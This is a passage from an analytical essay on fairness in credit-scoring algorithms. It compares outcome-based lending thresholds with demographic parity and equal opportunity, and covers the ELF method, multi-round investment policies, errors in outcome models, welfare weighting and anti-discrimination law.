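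3. It calculates a cautious lower limit for the group's average outcome. If that limit is above the minimum, ELF returns the classifier. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Weber and colleagues prove that the chance that ELF returns a classifier that misses the minimum is no higher than the limit the user set. They also prove that, under further conditions and given enough data, ELF will almost certainly find an acceptable classifier if one exists.

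The second step works only if the old system had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make. A bank that has never lent to anyone with a score of 660 has no records of how such loans affect borrowers. It would have to approve some of those applicants at random first, as in the South African experiment. The guarantee also assumes that decisions still affect people as they did when the records began. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption when each outcome takes years to observe.

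A test of ELF used American foster care records to predict which young people would have a full-time job after leaving care. The aim was to leave neither Black nor white youths worse off on average than under an existing classifier. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a classifier that left either group worse off. Classifiers trained to meet parity rules, including demographic parity and equal opportunity, always left Black youths worse off. ELF needed at least 1,000 training examples to return a classifier, and its accuracy with 1,000 was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the other methods. With 4,096 examples it returned a classifier 91% of the time, and its accuracy approached theirs as the data grew.

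These results are weak evidence about lending, because Weber and colleagues generated the delayed outcomes with a formula. It makes each person's outcome a weighted sum of the classifier's prediction and random noise, so a positive prediction always helps and nobody is harmed by failing. To do no worse than the old classifier, a new one only has to give each group positive predictions at least as often. The test shows that ELF can meet a target that the other methods weren't given, but not that it can find a harm threshold. ELF's guarantee should cover that case too if the records include the harm.

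### The cost of fairness in one round and over many

Jabbari and Wang also set a target for outcomes, but theirs is a limit on the gap between the groups' average scores after selection. They define the price of fairness as the largest share of maximum profit that the lender could lose by meeting this limit in any possible population.

In a single round, that price can be close to 100%. As the permitted gap shrinks to zero, so does the share of profit the lender can be sure of keeping, even if the two groups start with almost identical score distributions. To stop the gap from growing at all in the original lending example, the bank would have to lend to 40% of group A and cut group B's selection rate from 60% to about 14%, which would reduce its profit by 80%.

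Jabbari and Wang find that the cost to the bank can almost disappear over many rounds of lending. Their "investment" policy lends to everyone who gains on average from a loan, which in the 2018 paper's terms means setting each group's selection rate at β*. The bank loses money on some of these borrowers at first, but their scores tend to rise until they reach the top of the scale, where lending to them is profitable. Jabbari and Wang describe the early losses as a down payment.

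The difficulty is that a borrower can gain on average and still default. In the original example, 30% of the borrowers with a score of 660 default in the first round and drop to 510. The policy then stops lending to them, so they never recover. Jabbari and Wang deal with this problem in two ways:

- If scores change after every loan, the policy lends only to people who have succeeded every time so far. The proof assumes that everyone who gains on average from a loan has only a very small chance of failing. If that chance is at most 1%, a loan is unprofitable only for a lender that loses more than 99 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The theorem therefore covers few of the people in whom an ordinary bank would need to invest.
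- If scores change only after many loans, luck averages out. The proof requires at least 5(c+ − c−) log T loans per person between updates, where T is the number of rounds. With the 2018 score changes and 100 rounds, that is about 5,000 loans.

They also assume that the better-placed group's lead doesn't come only from having fewer people with very low scores. In the original example, much of it does, since 60% of group A and 20% of group B are below the borrower's break-even point. If everyone above that point eventually reached 850 and everyone below it kept the same score, the gap would grow from 96 points to 132.

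The investment policy did better in Jabbari and Wang's simulation than these conditions would lead us to expect. The simulation followed a million invented people for 100 rounds. Their chance of success rose steadily with score, from 0 to 1, which breaks one of the assumptions behind the first proof. The policy still narrowed the gap and earned more than the three alternatives, one of which maximised each round's profit. Jabbari and Wang used the American credit data only for their single-round experiments, so the long-run result has no support from real score distributions yet.

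### If the estimate of Δ is wrong

The most obvious objection to choosing thresholds by outcome is that nobody has a reliable model of how loans affect borrowers. *The Long Arc of Fairness*, which favours judging policies by their later effects, concedes that such models are difficult to build and that standard machine learning datasets rarely follow people over time. Liu and colleagues likewise say that their policy's value as a basis for regulation depends on how accurate the outcome model is.

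If Δ rises with the score, the bank can find β* without knowing how large Δ is at each score, because β* depends only on where Δ changes sign. In the original example, the best rate for group A is 40% whether a default lowers the borrower's score by 35 points or by 170.

A large enough error still harms the group. Suppose a default really lowers a borrower's score by 250 points. The bank lends to 40% of group A, expecting to raise the group's average score by 7.5 points, but lowers it by 2.5. A small budget limits the harm. With a budget of 6 units, the bank lends to only 22% of the group and the average rises by about 1.6 points, although maximising profit would have raised it by 4.25.

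In the British evidence on expensive loans, borrowers with better scores lost more. If Δ falls as the score rises, lending to the highest scorers first is no longer best for the group, and Proposition 4.2 doesn't apply.

Anyone who supports a parity rule because it will help group A is also relying on a belief about Δ, even if they never write it down, so uncertainty about Δ is a problem for them too. This uncertainty is a stronger objection to the outcome-based policy only for people who support parity for some other reason.

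### Refusing loans for the applicant's own good

Under the outcome-based policy, the bank refuses the 20 people in group A with a score of 580 because a loan would lower their scores on average, even though six of them would have repaid. Some of the 20 may know things about their prospects that the score doesn't reflect, and they might reasonably object to a bank or regulator deciding for them.

But a bank with no fairness rule refuses the same 20 people because they are unprofitable. As long as the bank is more cautious than the borrower needs to be, the outcome-based policy never takes a loan away from anyone who would have had one under profit maximisation. The objection is stronger for the lender with collateral described earlier, which profits from loans that hurt its customers. There the policy would cut group A's selection rate from 60% to 40%, ending loans that both the lender and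 the applicants wanted. A regulator could instead require the lender to tell applicants their odds and let them choose, though I doubt this would protect people who need money urgently.

The choice of outcome also matters here. The extra loans in South Africa helped borrowers but barely changed their credit scores, so a lender trying to maximise scores would have had no reason to make those loans.

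### Gains that hide losses

When the bank lends to 40% of group A, the average rises by 7.5 points, but ten people default and lose 150 points each. A regulator could add a rule that no more than a fifth of group A's borrowers may default. The bank would then lend to 20% of the group, expected defaults would fall from ten to four, and the average would rise by 6 points instead of 7.5.

Comparing averages can't show whether that is a good trade, because that is an ethical question. In their paper on classification and welfare, Hu and Chen show that any set of decisions can be described as the choice of a planner who assigns a weight to each person's welfare. Maximising the group's average gives a point the same weight whoever gains or loses it. Someone who cares most about the worst-off would choose different weights, and might not accept ten serious losses in exchange for thirty smaller gains.

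### Three measures of benefit

Which of the two parity rules is better can also depend on what counts as a benefit. Suppose group A is a tenth of the customers, and the bank and borrowers have their usual gains and losses. In group A, 40% have a 95% chance of repaying, 20% have a 60% chance and 40% have a 5% chance. In group B, 60% have a 95% chance, 20% have an 85% chance and 20% have a 75% chance.

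| | No rule | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates (A, B) | 40%, 80% | 60%, 60% | 48.7%, 80% |
| Change in group A's average score | +25.5 | +22.5 | +24.2 |
| Growth in the gap between the groups' averages | 21.0 | 15.75 | 22.3 |

Equal opportunity is better for group A's average score, while demographic parity gives more of group A access to credit and keeps the gap between the groups smaller. The gap is smaller only because the bank stops lending to the people in group B with an 85% chance of repaying, which doesn't benefit anyone in group A.

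Even for someone who cares only about access to loans, demographic parity is an inefficient way to increase it. Parity costs the bank 65 units per thousand customers here. For the same money, the bank could lend to 72% of group A without changing its lending to group B. This would be a poor policy by the other measures, since nearly all the additional borrowers would default, but it shows that the number of people in group A who get loans can't be the reason for insisting on equal rates.

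Hu and Chen measured a group's welfare as the share of its members who receive a positive decision when they found that a stricter fairness constraint can leave both groups worse off. On American census data, this share rose and fell irregularly as they tightened the constraint. This can't happen under the demographic parity penalty described above, because giving that penalty more weight never lowers group A's selection rate. They studied classifiers trained with a common mathematical substitute for parity, which limits the link between group membership and a person's distance from the cut-off. Reducing that link affects individual decisions in ways that are hard to predict, and sometimes changes none of them.

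### Parity as something owed

Some people would defend parity even if it left group A's scores lower, perhaps because they think every group has a claim to an equal share of opportunities, or that creditworthy people deserve the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Evidence about average scores doesn't refute either view. Hu and Chen accept that a sum of welfare leaves out some reasons to limit inequality, but they object that if nobody states those reasons, a fairness rule can hurt disadvantaged people merely to improve a metric.

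*The Long Arc of Fairness* recommends stating the ethical goal, then choosing a metric, then modelling the effects. It gives the example of quotas for women on European company boards. A report for the European Commission listed several goals for such measures, including helping women compete for positions and ensuring a balance of men and women in bodies with significant power. Equal representation is valuable in itself if the goal is balance, but it is at most a sign of progress if the goal is to help women compete. In that case, a quota that has to stay in force forever suggests that the underlying conditions haven't improved.

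Access to credit seems to me closer to the first kind of goal. A loan is useful mainly for what the borrower can do with it, whereas a seat on a board gives its holder some power immediately. There is still a reasonable case for equal access where past lenders shut a group out, because refusing its members again may insult them as well as harm them financially.

Equal treatment isn't clearly a reason to prefer parity either. Under both rules in the original example, the bank sets a lower threshold for group A, so an applicant with a score of 660 would get a loan in group A but not in group B. Some people would call that unequal treatment. Others would reply that a score of 660 means something different for a person who faced more obstacles to reach it. The outcome-based policy also sets a lower threshold for group A, so the same complaint applies to it.

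*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) proposes a compromise that first rules out any policy if another would be better for one group and no worse for the other, and then chooses the fairest remaining policy. Fairness can therefore affect how the benefits are divided, but it can't be a reason to choose a policy that leaves both groups worse off than another would.

### Whether lenders may use separate thresholds

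Lenders can rarely set separate thresholds by race or sex legally. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to treat applicants differently on either ground, except in special-purpose credit programs, which serve people with particular social needs. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to bar for-profit lenders from using race, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programs, so the exception may no longer help an ordinary bank. In the European Union, Directive 2000/43 forbids discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in access to services, and Directive 2004/113 does the same for sex. Both allow member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages, but neither gives a bank a general right to design its own. *The Long Arc of Fairness* quotes Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union in support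 of positive action, but that article covers working life, not lending.

A bank could avoid the problem by lowering one threshold for everyone. In the original example, lending to all applicants with a score of 660 or more would raise group A's average score by 7.5 points, the most that any policy can achieve, and group B's by 33. The bank would lose 105 of its 275 units of profit per thousand customers. The policy would violate demographic parity, because the bank would lend to 40% of group A and 80% of group B. It would also violate equal opportunity, because among people who would repay, the bank would lend to 75% in group A and 94% in group B.
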